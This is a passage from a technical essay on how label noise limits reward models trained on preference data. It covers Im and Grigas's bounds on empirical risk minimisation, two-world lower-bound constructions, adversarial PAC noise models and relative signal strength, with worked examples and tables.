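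3. With high probability, the average loss on n training labels is within G(n) of the expected loss for all classifiers in the class at once, and G(n) shrinks to zero as n grows. For linear classifiers with bounded weights and inputs, it shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

Under these assumptions, ERM's risk on gold labels exceeds the lowest risk in the class by at most 3Cρ + 4G(n), with high probability. More data reduces only the second term. Im and Grigas call the first term the irreducible error.

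The term 3Cρ is larger than it needs to be. A wrong label changes the loss by at most C, so the noisy and clean risks differ by at most Cν. By the same argument as before, the irreducible error is then at most 2Cν. This bound is tighter because ν is never larger than ρ. One inequality in the published proof fails for some combinations of posterior and flip rates (for example, η = 1 with ρ₊ = 0 and ρ₋ above zero), but the theorem is still true because the simpler argument above implies it.

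An upper bound on a method's error cannot show that the method is optimal. For instance, *The Exploration of Error Bounds in Classification with Noisy Labels* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) bounds the excess risk of deep networks trained on noisy labels, but another method might still do much better than that bound. Ruling this out requires a lower bound on error that applies to every method.

### Two worlds that produce the same labels

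Im and Grigas prove such a limit by describing two worlds in which the right answers differ but the recorded labels look the same. Each world has three kinds of pair, a, b and c, which examples from Pan and colleagues can illustrate. In pairs of kind a, only the first reply keeps the user's 10 AM appointment, so the gold label is certain to favour it and η = 1. In pairs of kind c, only the second reply does, so η = 0. In pairs of kind b, three quarters of the total, the first reply offers practical help and the second offers reassurance.

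The two worlds differ only on b. With ρ = 0.2, the construction goes as follows.

1. In the first world, the gold label favours practical help slightly more often than not, with η = 1/(2 − ρ), or 0.556. Annotators who should choose practical help choose reassurance ρ/2 of the time, or 10%, and they make no mistakes in the other direction. The noisy posterior is 0.9 × 0.556 = 0.5.
2. In the second world, the gold label slightly favours reassurance, with η = (1 − ρ)/(2 − ρ), or 0.444. Annotators who should choose reassurance choose practical help 10% of the time. The noisy posterior is 0.444 + 0.1 × 0.556, which is again 0.5.
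3. On a and c, the flip rates are the same in both worlds. The recorded labels therefore have the same distribution everywhere, and a learner who sees only those labels has no way to tell which world produced them.
4. Whatever the method, it has some probability p of choosing practical help on b, and p is the same in both worlds. It chooses wrongly with probability 1 − p in the first world and p in the second. These add up to one, so a method that does better in one world does worse in the other by the same amount.
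5. A wrong choice on b costs |2η − 1| = ρ/(2 − ρ), or 0.111, which is at least ρ/2.

To finish the proof, Im and Grigas use a variant of Fano's inequality, a standard limit on how reliably anyone can identify the source of a dataset. It implies that the two error probabilities add up to at least one third. Multiplying this by the excess risk per error, ρ/2, and by the share of pairs of kind b, ¾, gives a total excess risk of at least ρ/8 over the two worlds. At least one world therefore has an excess risk of at least ρ/16, which is 1.25% for ρ = 0.2. The proof doesn't need Fano's inequality, because the error probabilities add up to exactly one, and using that fact triples the bound to 3ρ/16.

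More data does not help, because annotators split evenly on pairs of kind b in both worlds. A million labels on these pairs would only measure that split more precisely. Asking more annotators about each pair would not help either, as long as they came from the same population.

Pairs of kind a and c are *anchor points*, pairs whose gold label is certain. Im and Grigas include them because they are enough to solve the problem when the flip rates are the same for every pair. If 8% of the labels on a are then wrong, ρ₊ must be 8% everywhere. Labels on c give ρ₋ in the same way, and once both rates are known, any other pair's clean posterior can be calculated from its noisy one. *Classification with unknown class-conditional label noise on non-compact feature spaces* (2019), whose proof Im and Grigas adapted, works out how fast a learner can improve under this kind of noise. Having to estimate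 the flip rates can slow learning, especially if few pairs have a nearly certain gold label.

When flip rates vary from pair to pair, the anchor points lose their value. Annotators who never misread an appointment time may still choose reassuring answers too often. A developer who uses their accuracy on appointment times to correct their choices about reassurance has to assume that the two are related.

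### A sharper version of the argument

The published lower bound uses only half of the noise that the assumptions allow, because the flip rates on b add up to ρ/2. Im and Grigas do not make the following calculation, but it requires only their noise model.

Let ρ be 0.2 again, and let annotators err in only one direction, at the full rate of 20%. In the first world, η is 0.625 and annotators reject the practical answer 20% of the time when it is better, so η̃ = 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. In the second world, η is 0.375 and they reject the reassuring answer 20% of the time when it is better, so η̃ = 0.375 + 0.2 × 0.625 = 0.5. The labels are still indistinguishable from coin flips, but a wrong choice now adds 0.25 to the error. Averaged over the two worlds, any method's error on these pairs is at least 0.125 above the lowest possible. Anchor points can be as rare as one likes, so the excess error over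 the whole dataset can come arbitrarily close to 0.125, ten times the published bound.

For any ρ up to one half, a wrong choice in this construction has an error ρ/(1 − ρ) above the lowest possible, and every method has an average excess error of at least half that. At ρ = ½, a wrong choice has an excess error of one. The gold label then always favours the first answer in one world and the second in the other, while the recorded labels are split evenly in both.

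The same calculation limits how much ERM can lose. With unlimited labels and a sufficiently flexible network, ERM chooses the worse answer only where the noise has removed the better answer's majority. If the first answer is better, its majority is harder to remove when η is larger, and annotators do the most damage when all their mistakes go against it. The first answer's share of the labels is then (1 − ρ)η, which equals one half when η = 1/(2(1 − ρ)). At that point the loss from a wrong choice is ρ/(1 − ρ). On pairs with a larger η, the majority stays correct, so ERM never loses more than ρ/(1 − ρ). The best possible method must lose at least half that much on some problem, so ERM is within a factor of two of the best method in the worst case.

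ERM does worst when very slightly more than half of the recorded labels favour the worse answer. If the labels split exactly evenly, ERM's choice is effectively random, and no method does better on average over the two worlds. But if 49.9% of labels favour the better answer, then with enough labels ERM chooses the worse one every time and loses almost 0.25. A method given ρ could choose at random on such pairs and halve the loss. *Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024), which measures noise by relative signal strength, also concludes that ERM is nearly optimal and finds a similar gap. In its analysis, a learner who knew where the signal was too weak could guess at random there.

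A developer could also always choose practical help when the votes are close. This rule makes no mistakes on b in the first world but loses 0.25 on every such pair in the second, so its average loss across the two worlds is still 0.125. Any method that corrects noisy labels faces the same trade-off. It can do better than ERM if its assumptions about annotators rule out the wrong world, or worse if they rule out the right one. Gold labels could show which world is real.

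### Close calls and the size of the floor

Theorists who study classification often assume a *margin condition*, which limits the share of pairs with a clean posterior η close to one half. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives a medical example: if pneumonia is clearly distinguishable from its absence, few patients should be borderline cases. Formally, the share of pairs with η within ξ of one half, excluding those at exactly one half, is at most C_α·ξ^α. The constants C_α and α describe how rare these pairs are.

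Im and Grigas state that their lower bound holds even under this condition, but it does so only if C_α can be large. In their construction with ρ = 0.2, three quarters of all pairs have a clean posterior just 0.056 from one half. With α = 1, C_α must then be at least 13.5, and it must be almost 150 when ρ = 0.02. If the constants are fixed in advance, the construction has to use fewer pairs of kind b as ρ shrinks, and the bound falls faster than in proportion to ρ.

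A margin condition can make the noise floor much lower than the worst-case bounds suggest, though it doesn't remove it. Suppose the clean posterior η is spread evenly between 0 and 1. With ρ = 0.2, noise can overturn the majority only on pairs with η between 0.375 and 0.625, a quarter of the total. On many of those, η is so close to one half that a mistake adds little risk. Even if annotators erred in the most damaging direction on every one of them, ERM's excess risk with unlimited labels would be about 3.1%, compared with 25% when all pairs sit at the worst possible point. Halving ρ to 0.1 would reduce the 3.1% to about 0.6%.

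### In what sense ERM is optimal

In Im and Grigas's paper, "optimal" refers to the rate at which the error grows with the noise. Both of their bounds are proportional to ρ, but for the 0-1 loss the upper bound is 3ρ and the lower bound is ρ/16, which differ by a factor of 48. Based on the published constants alone, another method could have a worst-case excess risk 48 times lower than ERM's guarantee. The sharper calculation rules this out. The table compares the bounds when noisy labels are unlimited.

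| Cap on flip rates, ρ | Published lower bound for any method | Sharper lower bound for any method | Most that ERM can lose | Published upper bound for ERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.3% | 2.6% | 5.3% | 15% |
| 0.2 | 1.25% | 12.5% | 25% | 60% |
| 0.4 | 2.5% | 33.3% | 66.7% | 120% |

Excess risk cannot exceed 100%, so the published upper bound is uninformative once ρ reaches one third. Annotators who pick the worse answer 20% of the time, whichever answer is better, already have ρ = 0.4.

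The paper's abstract also doesn't match its theorems. The abstract describes the lower bound as proportional to the average noise rate, but in the theorems ρ is a cap on the noise rate of every pair. Suppose that annotators miss the better answer 60% of the time on one kind of pair that makes up 2% of the data, and label everything else perfectly. Then ρ is at least 0.6, and the published upper bound is 180%. But at most 1.2% of all labels are wrong, so the bound of 2ν limits the damage to 2.4%.

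The sharper construction can justify the abstract's wording. In both of its worlds, 0.2 × 0.625 = 12.5% of the labels are wrong, and every method has an excess risk of at least 12.5% in one of them. So if ν is the average noise rate, no method can guarantee an excess risk below ν, and ERM guarantees at most 2ν plus estimation error.

Even with the best constants, these guarantees cover the worst noise pattern in a large class, so they do not give the noise floor of a particular dataset. With 20% of labels wrong, the bound is 40% both when annotators err equally often in both directions, which leaves no floor, and when they favour long answers, which left a floor of 20% in the earlier example. If every gold label is certain and every flip rate is below one half, the majority is right on every pair, so ERM has no floor.

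Im and Grigas write that without further assumptions there is no need for more sophisticated methods such as correcting the loss or the labels. This is a fair reading of the theorem if we take "without further assumptions" literally. Most correction methods do make further assumptions. If those hold for a given dataset, the two-world argument does not apply, and a correction method may do much better than ERM.

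### Noise from an adversary

Arguments of this kind are older than the study of noise that varies between examples. They come from *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, the theory of how many examples a learner needs to find a nearly correct rule with high probability. In its basic form, the gold labels are certain and follow some rule in a known class, so the Bayes risk is zero and a classifier's error rate equals its excess risk.

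In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993), Kearns and Li studied an adversary who can replace a random fraction of the examples with anything. They used a two-world argument that they called the method of induced distributions. Suppose the goal is an error rate below 10%, and two candidate rules disagree about two examples, u and w. If the first rule is correct, u makes up 10% of the positive examples, and if the second is correct, w does. An adversary who controls one example in eleven inserts w in the first case and u in the second, so that u and w each make up one eleventh of the positive examples in both cases. The adversary treats the negative examples the same way, and the learner can no longer tell which rule is correct.

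In general, reaching an error of ε requires a noise rate below ε/(1 + ε). Kearns and Li note that 90% accuracy therefore requires less than about 10% noise. They also prove that ERM with the 0-1 loss, which chooses the rule with the fewest disagreements, works when the noise rate is below ε/4. So ERM was known to be optimal up to a factor of about four against this adversary thirty years before Im and Grigas reached a similar conclusion for noise that varies from pair to pair.

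Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (1999), in *PAC Learning with Nasty Noise*, gave the adversary more power by letting it see the whole sample before choosing which examples to corrupt. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, contrast both models with constant noise, under which many algorithms can reach any accuracy if the noise rate is not too close to one half. Against an adversary, the achievable error is of the same order as the noise rate.

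In ordinary preference data, annotators get labels wrong but don't change the prompts or answers, so the closest PAC model is one in which the adversary can change only labels. Studies of data poisoning cover corrupted prompts and answers. In one version of the label-only model, *agnostic noise*, the adversary chooses in advance how likely each label is to be wrong, with an overall error rate of at most ν. When gold labels are certain, this is equivalent to letting the flip rates vary freely as long as their average is at most ν.

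*Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) gives the lowest error that any method can guarantee in each of these models. This error depends on whether the method must make one fixed prediction per example or may choose at random. If its predictions must be fixed, ERM is optimal in all three models. The table shows the limits for unlimited data, with values at a 10% noise rate in brackets.

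| What the adversary can corrupt | Best error with fixed predictions (reached by ERM) | Best error with random predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Whole examples, selected at random | ν/(1 − ν) (11.1%) | ν/(2(1 − ν)) (5.6%) |
| Whole examples of its choice | 2ν (20%) | 1.5ν (15%) |
| Labels of its choice | 2ν (20%) | ν (10%) |

The last row has the same two values as the sharper version of the two-world argument, ν for the best method and 2ν for ERM, and for the same reason. Two candidate rules disagree only on a single example that makes up 2ν of the data, and the adversary makes each of its two labels equally likely. A method that commits to one answer is wrong on that example in one of the worlds, which gives an error of 2ν, while a method that picks an answer at random has an expected error of ν in both.

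Researchers had known since the 1990s that random predictions help a little. *Sample-efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise*, by Cesa-Bianchi, Dichterman and colleagues, covers the first of the three models, and Blanc credits it with a method whose error is six sevenths of ERM's at a reasonable sample size. Blanc's method reduces the error to half of ERM's. When only the labels are noisy, it runs ERM many times on reweighted data. Each run looks for the rule on which the current predictions do worst, and the method then adjusts the predictions accordingly. The final classifier draws several rules at random and takes a majority vote.

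In the worst case, another method can beat ERM by a factor of two. The improvement comes from hedging, which keeps the method from being wrong every time on a contested pair but does not identify the better answer.

Hedging can also increase error when the noise is mild. A simple imitation rule picks an answer for each pair with the same probability as an annotator would. If gold labels are certain, this rule is wrong exactly as often as the annotators, so its error is ν whatever the noise pattern, which matches the best possible guarantee. But if annotators make mistakes at a constant rate of 20%, the imitation rule's error stays at 20% however much data it has, while ERM's error falls to zero. A developer who believes that most noise is of this harmless kind would be wrong to give up ERM for a better worst case.

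Blanc points out that the limit of 2ν holds only if a single example appears many times. If no example is common, one can toss the coin once for each example and keep the result, so that fixed predictions have about the same error as random ones. In preference data, almost every pair is unique, so fixed predictions could in principle come close to ν as well. Blanc also notes that under agnostic noise, ERM falls short by a factor of two when the test labels are gold, but is already optimal when they carry the same noise as the training labels. A developer who tests only against noisy labels would therefore see no benefit from hedging.

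### How much data and how many votes

ERM may also need more labels than other methods to get close to its limit. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues studied this for the adversary who controls a random fraction of examples. Let Δ be how far the noise rate is below the highest tolerable rate, ε/(1 + ε). Let d be the VC dimension of the class of rules, which is the largest number of examples that the class can label in every possible way. Any method needs on the order of d/Δ + ε/Δ² examples. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* shows that ERM needs at least on the order of dε/Δ² when Δ is small compared with ε.

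With ε = 0.1, Δ = 0.01 and d = 1,000, these formulas give about 100,000 examples for the general limit and a million for ERM, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For at least one family of rules, another algorithm needs only roughly the smaller number. So ERM can have the best limiting error among methods with fixed predictions and still use more examples than necessary to approach it. The comparison assumes an adversary who can replace whole examples at nearly the highest tolerable rate, so it may not apply to ordinary annotation mistakes.

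Extra labels can reduce the error from chance variation, but not the error from sources that deviate from the true preferences. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) considers a learner that acts over many episodes. After each episode, it receives M labels comparing its behaviour with an alternative. The sources of these labels may deviate from the true preferences, and ω is the total deviation allowed over all episodes. The paper proves that for every learner there is some problem on which its total shortfall is at least on the order of the larger of two terms. The first comes from chance variation in the labels and is proportional to 1/√M, so quadrupling the number of labels per comparison halves it. The second is ω, which does not depend on M. If the sources deviate by a similar amount in every episode, ω grows in proportion to the number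 of episodes, so the average shortfall per episode never reaches zero.

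## On which prompts does more data help, and on which does it not?

The bounds of Im and Grigas describe the noise in a whole dataset by a single number, so they cannot distinguish prompts where ERM will eventually find the better answer from prompts where it never will. Two invented datasets, both with a certain gold label for every pair, show how much this number can leave out.

In the *uniform* dataset, annotators pick the worse answer 40% of the time on every pair. In the *patchy* dataset, they pick the worse answer 5% of the time on 90% of the pairs. In the other 10%, one answer is short and correct and the other is long and wrong, and annotators pick the wrong one 70% of the time.

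Wrong labels make up 40% of the uniform dataset but only 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 70% = 11.5% of the patchy one. Two annotators agree 52% of the time on the uniform dataset and 87% on the patchy one. The accuracy ceilings are 60% and 92.5%, respectively. A developer choosing between the two based on these figures would buy the patchy one.

The majority is right on every pair in the uniform dataset, so ERM's excess risk falls to zero with enough labels. In the patchy dataset, the majority is wrong on a tenth of the pairs, so ERM's excess risk settles at 10%. The table shows how often a majority vote picks the worse answer, depending on how many labels each kind of pair has.

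| Labels per kind of pair | Error, uniform dataset | Error, patchy dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 35% | 8.5% |
| 11 | 25% | 9.2% |
| 51 | 7% | 10.0% |
| 101 | 2% | 10.0% |

On pairs where most annotators wrongly prefer the longer answer, more labels make the majority vote less accurate. A single label is wrong 70% of the time, a majority of 11 labels is wrong 92% of the time, and a majority of 101 is almost always wrong. The noise floor therefore depends on where the majority is wrong, not on how much annotators disagree. The general upper bound on the floor, twice the share of wrong labels, is 80% for the uniform dataset and 23% for the patchy one, even though the patchy dataset has the higher floor.

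### Relative signal strength

Zhu and colleagues capture the difference with a quantity that they calculate separately for every pair. *Relative signal strength* is the noisy posterior's distance from one half divided by the clean posterior's:

M(x) = (η̃(x) − ½) / (η(x) − ½), or 0 where this ratio is negative.

If M is 1, the noisy labels favour the better answer as strongly as gold labels would. If M is 0.2, they favour it only a fifth as strongly. If M is 0, they split evenly or favour the wrong answer. Where the gold labels are evenly split, Zhu and colleagues set M to infinity, because neither choice adds to the excess risk.

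Instance-only noise multiplies the posterior's distance from one half by 1 − 2ρ, so

M(x) = 1 − 2ρ(x),

whatever the value of η. A flip rate of 10% leaves a signal of 0.8, and a flip rate of 40% leaves 0.2. The uniform dataset has a signal of 0.2 everywhere. The patchy dataset has a signal of 0.9 on nine tenths of its pairs and none on the rest.

When the two flip rates differ, the signal also depends on η:

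M = 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋ − (ρ₊ − ρ₋)/(2η − 1), or 0 where this is negative.

The last term grows without limit as η approaches one half, so even a mild bias can outweigh a slight gold preference. The earlier example of annotators who like long answers, with ρ₊ = 0.3 and ρ₋ = 0.05, shows the range of effects. Here η is the probability that the gold label favours the short answer.

| η | η̃ | Relative signal strength |
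|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| 0.6 | 0.44 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.31 | 1.90 |
| 0.2 | 0.18 | 1.07 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

The same bias weakens the signal on prompts where the short answer is clearly better, destroys it where the short answer is slightly better, and nearly doubles it where the long answer is slightly better. A signal above 1 means that a noisy label is more informative about the majority view than a gold label is.

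*Classification with imperfect training labels* (Cannings, Fan and Samworth, 2018) proved that label noise can sometimes make a classifier learn faster. The same could happen with preferences. Suppose the gold label is the view of one randomly chosen user, and 60% of users prefer the first answer. Annotators who try to guess what most users want might pick the first answer 80% of the time. At least a fifth of their labels would differ from the gold label, but the first answer's share would be 30 percentage points above an even split instead of 10, making the signal three times as strong.

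### From agreement with annotators to agreement with gold labels

A reward model's *noisy excess risk* is the amount by which its accuracy on fresh noisy labels falls short of the accuracy ceiling. Zhu and colleagues prove an inequality that turns this shortfall into a limit on the excess risk that matters. For any model and any threshold κ above zero,

excess risk on gold labels ≤ (share of pairs with M ≤ κ) + (1/κ) × (noisy excess risk).

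The proof splits the pairs by whether M exceeds κ. On any pair, picking the less likely label adds |2η − 1| to a model's risk on gold labels and |2η̃ − 1| to its risk on noisy ones. Where M exceeds κ, the same answer is more likely under both kinds of label, so a model that picks the other answer is wrong under both, and its mistake adds less than 1/κ times as much to the gold risk as to the noisy risk. On all other pairs, a mistake adds at most 1 to the gold risk.

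Theorists call this kind of result an oracle inequality because the guarantee is as good as if someone had known the best threshold in advance, even though the model never uses κ.

Being able to choose κ helps when a few pairs are very noisy. Suppose the flip rate is 10% on 99% of pairs and 49% on the remaining 1%, and a model falls 0.1 percentage points short of the accuracy ceiling on noisy labels. Menon and colleagues had already shown that under instance-only noise, the excess risk on gold labels is at most the noisy excess risk divided by 1 − 2ρ_max, where ρ_max is the highest flip rate of any pair. Here that bound is 0.1%/0.02, or 5%. The oracle inequality can instead count the noisiest 1% of pairs as errors and divide by 0.8 for the rest, which gives a bound of about 1.1%. If the shortfall were below about 0.02 percentage points, including the noisiest pairs would give a tighter bound.

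Cannings and colleagues had an inequality of the same form, mainly for the case where gold and noisy labels have the same Bayes classifier. An appendix to their paper drops that condition and adds a term for the excess risk of the noisy Bayes classifier, which is the noise floor. Zhu and colleagues instead assign a loss of 1 to every pair without signal. If a tenth of all pairs have η = 0.6 and annotator bias reverses the majority on all of them, their inequality allows a floor of up to 10%. But a wrong choice on such a pair has an excess risk of only 0.2, so the actual floor is 2%.

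### What ERM guarantees and what no method can beat

Zhu and colleagues then consider all problems in which at least a share 1 − ε of the pairs has a signal above κ. Given n noisy labels, the expected excess risk of any method on at least one of these problems is

at least ε/2 + Ω((1/κ)√(1/n)).

For ERM with the 0-1 loss, the expected excess risk on every one of these problems is

at most ε + Õ((1/κ)√(V/n)).

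V is the VC dimension of the model class, and the upper bound requires this class to contain the Bayes classifier for noisy labels. Ω omits a constant factor, and Õ also omits logarithmic factors.

The terms with n describe chance variation on pairs that have a signal, and they shrink with more data. In the construction behind the lower bound, the n labels are spread over roughly V kinds of pair, so each kind gets about n/V labels. If the noisy labels for one kind favor a response by less than about √(V/n), that preference is hard to tell from an even split. The gold labels favor the same response 1/κ times as strongly, so each mistake adds 1/κ times as much error as it would if the labels were gold.

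The terms with ε do not shrink with more data. In the same construction, all annotators choose the first answer on a share ε of the pairs, while the gold label may favour either answer. The annotators' labels are the same in both cases, as in the two-world argument, so any method is wrong on these pairs half the time on average.

The remaining factor of two is the gap mentioned earlier. The lower bound applies even to a learner that is told which pairs have no signal and guesses at random on them, whereas ERM follows the annotators and incurs the full error ε when they are wrong. With K possible labels, the lower bound's term is (1 − 1/K)ε, so the gap is small for images in ten categories and widest for a choice between two answers.

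For two answers, changing the construction closes the gap, although Zhu and colleagues do not make this change. Suppose that there are many kinds of pair, and annotators favour the first answer 95% of the time on each. The first answer is in fact better on nine tenths of the kinds, and the second is better on the other tenth, which could be any tenth. Because the learner sees the same 95% majority on every kind, it cannot tell which kinds the annotators get wrong. On any given kind, it will be wrong one time in ten if it trusts them and nine times in ten if it overrules them. So every method has an average excess risk of at least 10%, which is exactly what ERM has.

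This is consistent with the earlier finding that random guessing can halve ERM's worst-case loss. Guessing helps when the wrong majorities are narrow, because the learner can use close votes to decide where to hedge. When nearly all annotators make the same mistake, the vote isn't close, so the learner can't tell that it should hedge.

The sampling terms of the two bounds have a similar form but differ greatly in size. For a VC dimension of 1,000, a million labels and a signal near 1, the constants in the paper's appendix give a lower bound of about 0.001% and an upper bound of about 140%. The theory shows how the error changes with the signal and the number of labels, but it can't be used to predict how large the error will be for a given reward model.

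### The price of a weak signal

The sampling term is proportional to 1/(κ√n), so halving the signal κ quadruples the number of labels n needed for the same guarantee. Under instance-only noise, it takes 1/(1 − 2ρ)² noisy labels to replace one gold label.

| Flip rate ρ | Signal 1 − 2ρ | Noisy labels per gold label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 6.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 25 |
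| 0.45 | 0.1 | 100 |
| 0.49 | 0.02 | 2,500 |

A type of pair with a flip rate of 0.4 needs about 16 times as many labels as one with a flip rate of 0.1. Raising the flip rate from 0.4 to 0.49 multiplies the number of labels needed by another 100, although the share of wrong labels rises by only nine percentage points.

The same factor appears in the oldest theorem on the subject, which Angluin and Laird published in 1988 for constant noise. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, restates it for the case where one of finitely many rules is perfect. If |H| is the number of rules, ERM finds a rule with an error below e, with probability at least 1 − δ, whenever the number of labels is at least

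2 ln(2|H|/δ) / (e²(1 − 2ρ)²).

For example, a rule with 1,000 yes-or-no settings can take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ forms. To get its error below 5% with 95% confidence, about 870,000 labels are enough at a flip rate of 0.1, and about 14 million at 0.4.

These figures come from upper bounds, so they show how many labels suffice and not how many are necessary. Cannings and colleagues provide stronger evidence for the factor itself. They studied the nearest-neighbour method, which classifies a new example by a majority vote among the k most similar training examples. Under regularity conditions and in five or more dimensions, they worked out its excess risk exactly, apart from terms that become negligible with more data:

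B₁/(k(1 − 2ρ)²) + B₂(k/n)^(4/d).

Here d is the number of dimensions, and B₁ and B₂ are constants that depend on the problem but not on the noise. The first term comes from chance variation in the votes, and the second from neighbours that are not similar enough. Constant noise affects only the votes. If both n and k grow by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ρ)², the expression returns to its value for gold labels. The number of labels therefore has to grow by the same factor in any number of dimensions.

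For clear-cut pairs, the true ratio can be larger than 16. Suppose the gold label is certain and a majority vote should be wrong at most 1% of the time. Five labels are enough at a flip rate of 0.1, but about 130 are needed at 0.4. The simple bound assumes every label is as variable as a coin flip, which is nearly true at 0.4 but too pessimistic at 0.1.

A developer who can choose which pairs to label faces a trade-off. Extra labels on pairs with a strong signal soon stop helping because the majority is already clear. Extra labels on pairs with a weak signal help for much longer, though each one adds little. On pairs with no signal, extra labels strengthen the wrong conclusion. A pair with 55 votes for the first answer and 45 for the second could belong to any of these groups, depending on the gold labels.

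### When weak signals are common

The bounds with a fixed κ write off every pair whose signal is weak, even though enough labels would settle it. Zhu and colleagues therefore also give a version in which weak signals may occur as long as they are not too common. They assume that for every κ above zero, the share of pairs with M ≤ κ is at most

ε + C_α κ^α.

This resembles the margin condition for close calls, but it restricts the signal that survives annotation and not the clean posterior. The constant ε no longer has to cover pairs with a weak signal, only those on which the annotators' majority is not right. A large α means that weak signals are rare. Under this condition, ERM's expected excess risk is at most

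ε + Õ(n^(−α/(2+2α))).

The bound comes from applying the oracle inequality with a threshold that falls as the amount of data grows, so that weaker and weaker signals count as learnable. ERM does not require knowing α or the threshold.

If flip rates are spread evenly between 0 and ½, the share of pairs with M ≤ κ is κ, so α = 1 and ε = 0. In Sun and colleagues' model, annotators come closer to guessing as two answers become more alike in quality. The share of pairs follows the same pattern in that model if the gold label is certain and near-ties are not unusually rare. When α = 1, the bound falls as n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many labels, rather than the four times needed when every signal exceeds a fixed level.

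That rate is probably too pessimistic. If the flip rates are again evenly spread and each kind of pair has its own majority vote, the vote picks the worse answer on about 4% of pairs with 100 labels per kind and about 2% with 400, so quadrupling the labels still halves the error. The bound is loose because it combines two worst cases that do not occur together here. Most of the remaining mistakes are on pairs with a very weak signal, and these mistakes hardly add to the noisy excess risk.

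### When the floor is zero

With constant noise below one half, there is no floor, and the guarantee is unusually strong. Diochnos derives it from a formula that holds for every model:

error on noisy labels = ρ + (1 − 2ρ) × error on gold labels.

At a flip rate of 30%, for example, models with gold errors of 10% and 20% have noisy errors of 34% and 38%. The noise brings the errors closer together but never changes their order. So the model with the lowest gold error in any class also has the lowest noisy error, even if every model in the class is poor.

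Instance-only noise below one half leaves the Bayes classifier unchanged but can change how other models rank by error. Suppose that 60% of pairs are easy, with no wrong labels, and the rest are hard, with a flip rate of 40%. Model A is wrong on half of the easy pairs and right on all the hard ones, for a gold error of 30%. Model B is right on all the easy pairs and wrong on all the hard ones, for a gold error of 40%. On noisy labels, A's error is 46% and B's is 24%, so ERM would choose B, the worse model, if the class contained only these two. The floor disappears only if the class contains the Bayes classifier or something close to it.

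Instance-only noise also leaves only one cut-off unchanged, the 50% cut-off that determines which answer is more likely to be better. If a developer wants to keep just the pairs on which at least 80% of gold labels would favour the first answer, Menon and colleagues show that the right cut-off for noisy labels depends on the flip rate, ρ. It is 74% where ρ is 0.1 and 56% where ρ is 0.4.

Zhu and colleagues ask which kinds of noise never create a floor, and give two conditions that are both necessary and sufficient. They state them for any number of labels. For two answers, they come to the following:

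- If every gold label is certain, the noise is harmless whichever answer is better on each pair, provided that ρ₊(x) and ρ₋(x) are both below one half. If either reaches one half on some pair, the majority can fail there.
- If the clean posteriors can take any value, the noise is harmless only if ρ₊(x) = ρ₋(x) < ½ on every pair, which is instance-only noise.

When gold labels are certain, the condition allows a great deal of bias. If annotators rejected a correct short answer 45% of the time and never rejected a correct long one, ERM would still learn to prefer the correct answer. Diochnos reports a similar result for an adversary who gets a chance to flip each label with a fixed probability below one half and can choose not to. If one of the available rules is perfect, ERM needs no more labels against this adversary than for random flips at the same rate.

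The condition for arbitrary posteriors allows no bias, but a small bias raises the risk only slightly. With ρ₊ = 0.11 and ρ₋ = 0.10, the majority is wrong only on pairs with η between 0.5 and 0.506, and each mistake adds at most 0.013 to the risk.

The condition of Cannings and colleagues covers everything between these extremes. For any pair with ρ₊ + ρ₋ < 1 on which the gold labels are not evenly balanced, the majority survives exactly when

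(ρ₊ − ρ₋) / ((2η − 1)(1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)) < 1.

At η = 1, this condition reduces to ρ₊ < ½, the same condition as when the gold labels are certain. As η approaches one half, it can hold on both sides only if the flip rates are equal. For values in between, it gives the same threshold as before for how clear a preference must be to withstand a given bias. For example, the threshold is 0.69 for short answers when annotators like long ones.

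This suggests that more specific prompts could remove the floor without changing the annotators. If a prompt leaves open whether the user wants a quick answer or a thorough one, the gold labels may split 60 to 40 in favour of the short answer, and the annotators' bias reverses the majority. If the prompt asks for a quick answer, the gold labels may split 90 to 10, and the same annotators get the majority right. Most of the pairs that a bias reverses therefore come from vague prompts, though each reversal adds less error there because the gold labels themselves are divided.

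Even when the floor is zero, a model trained on limited data can do badly. In a simulation, Zhu and colleagues trained logistic regression to separate two overlapping clouds of points, using 400 labels and flipping each with the same probability. Average test accuracy was 92% both without noise and at a flip rate of 30%, and 89% at 40%. At 45%, where the floor is still zero, accuracy ranged from 60% to 93% across runs. At 55%, the average fell to 20% because most labels were wrong and the model learned the opposite of the truth.

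### An estimate from human labels

Relative signal strength is hard to measure because it compares noisy labels with gold ones. Zhu and colleagues estimated it for CIFAR-10N, a set of small images that people sorted into ten categories. In the noisiest version, 40.21% of the labels are wrong.

They trained one linear classifier on the clean labels and another on the noisy labels, using the same image features for both. They then used the classifiers' predicted probabilities on held-out images to estimate the clean and noisy posteriors. From these estimates, they conjecture that the noisy labels have no signal on at most 4% of images. Weak signals were also rare enough to fit the condition with C_α and α. The classifier trained on clean labels reached 99.25% accuracy and the one trained on noisy labels reached 95.71%, which is consistent with the 4% estimate.

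So four labels in ten can be wrong while the most common label is right on nearly every image. However, the estimate depends on how well the two classifiers' probabilities match the true ones. A small error in them could change the result for images whose top categories have similar probabilities.

The 4% is also weak evidence about preferences, because with ten categories, more labels can be wrong before the correct one stops being the most common. If 60% of the people who see a picture of a cat mislabel it but split their votes among dogs, deer and frogs, "cat" can still be the most common label. With only two answers, all the wrong votes go to the same answer, so 60% wrong votes always produce the wrong majority. Zhu and colleagues show that symmetric noise is harmless with up to 90% wrong labels for ten categories, but only up to 50% for two.

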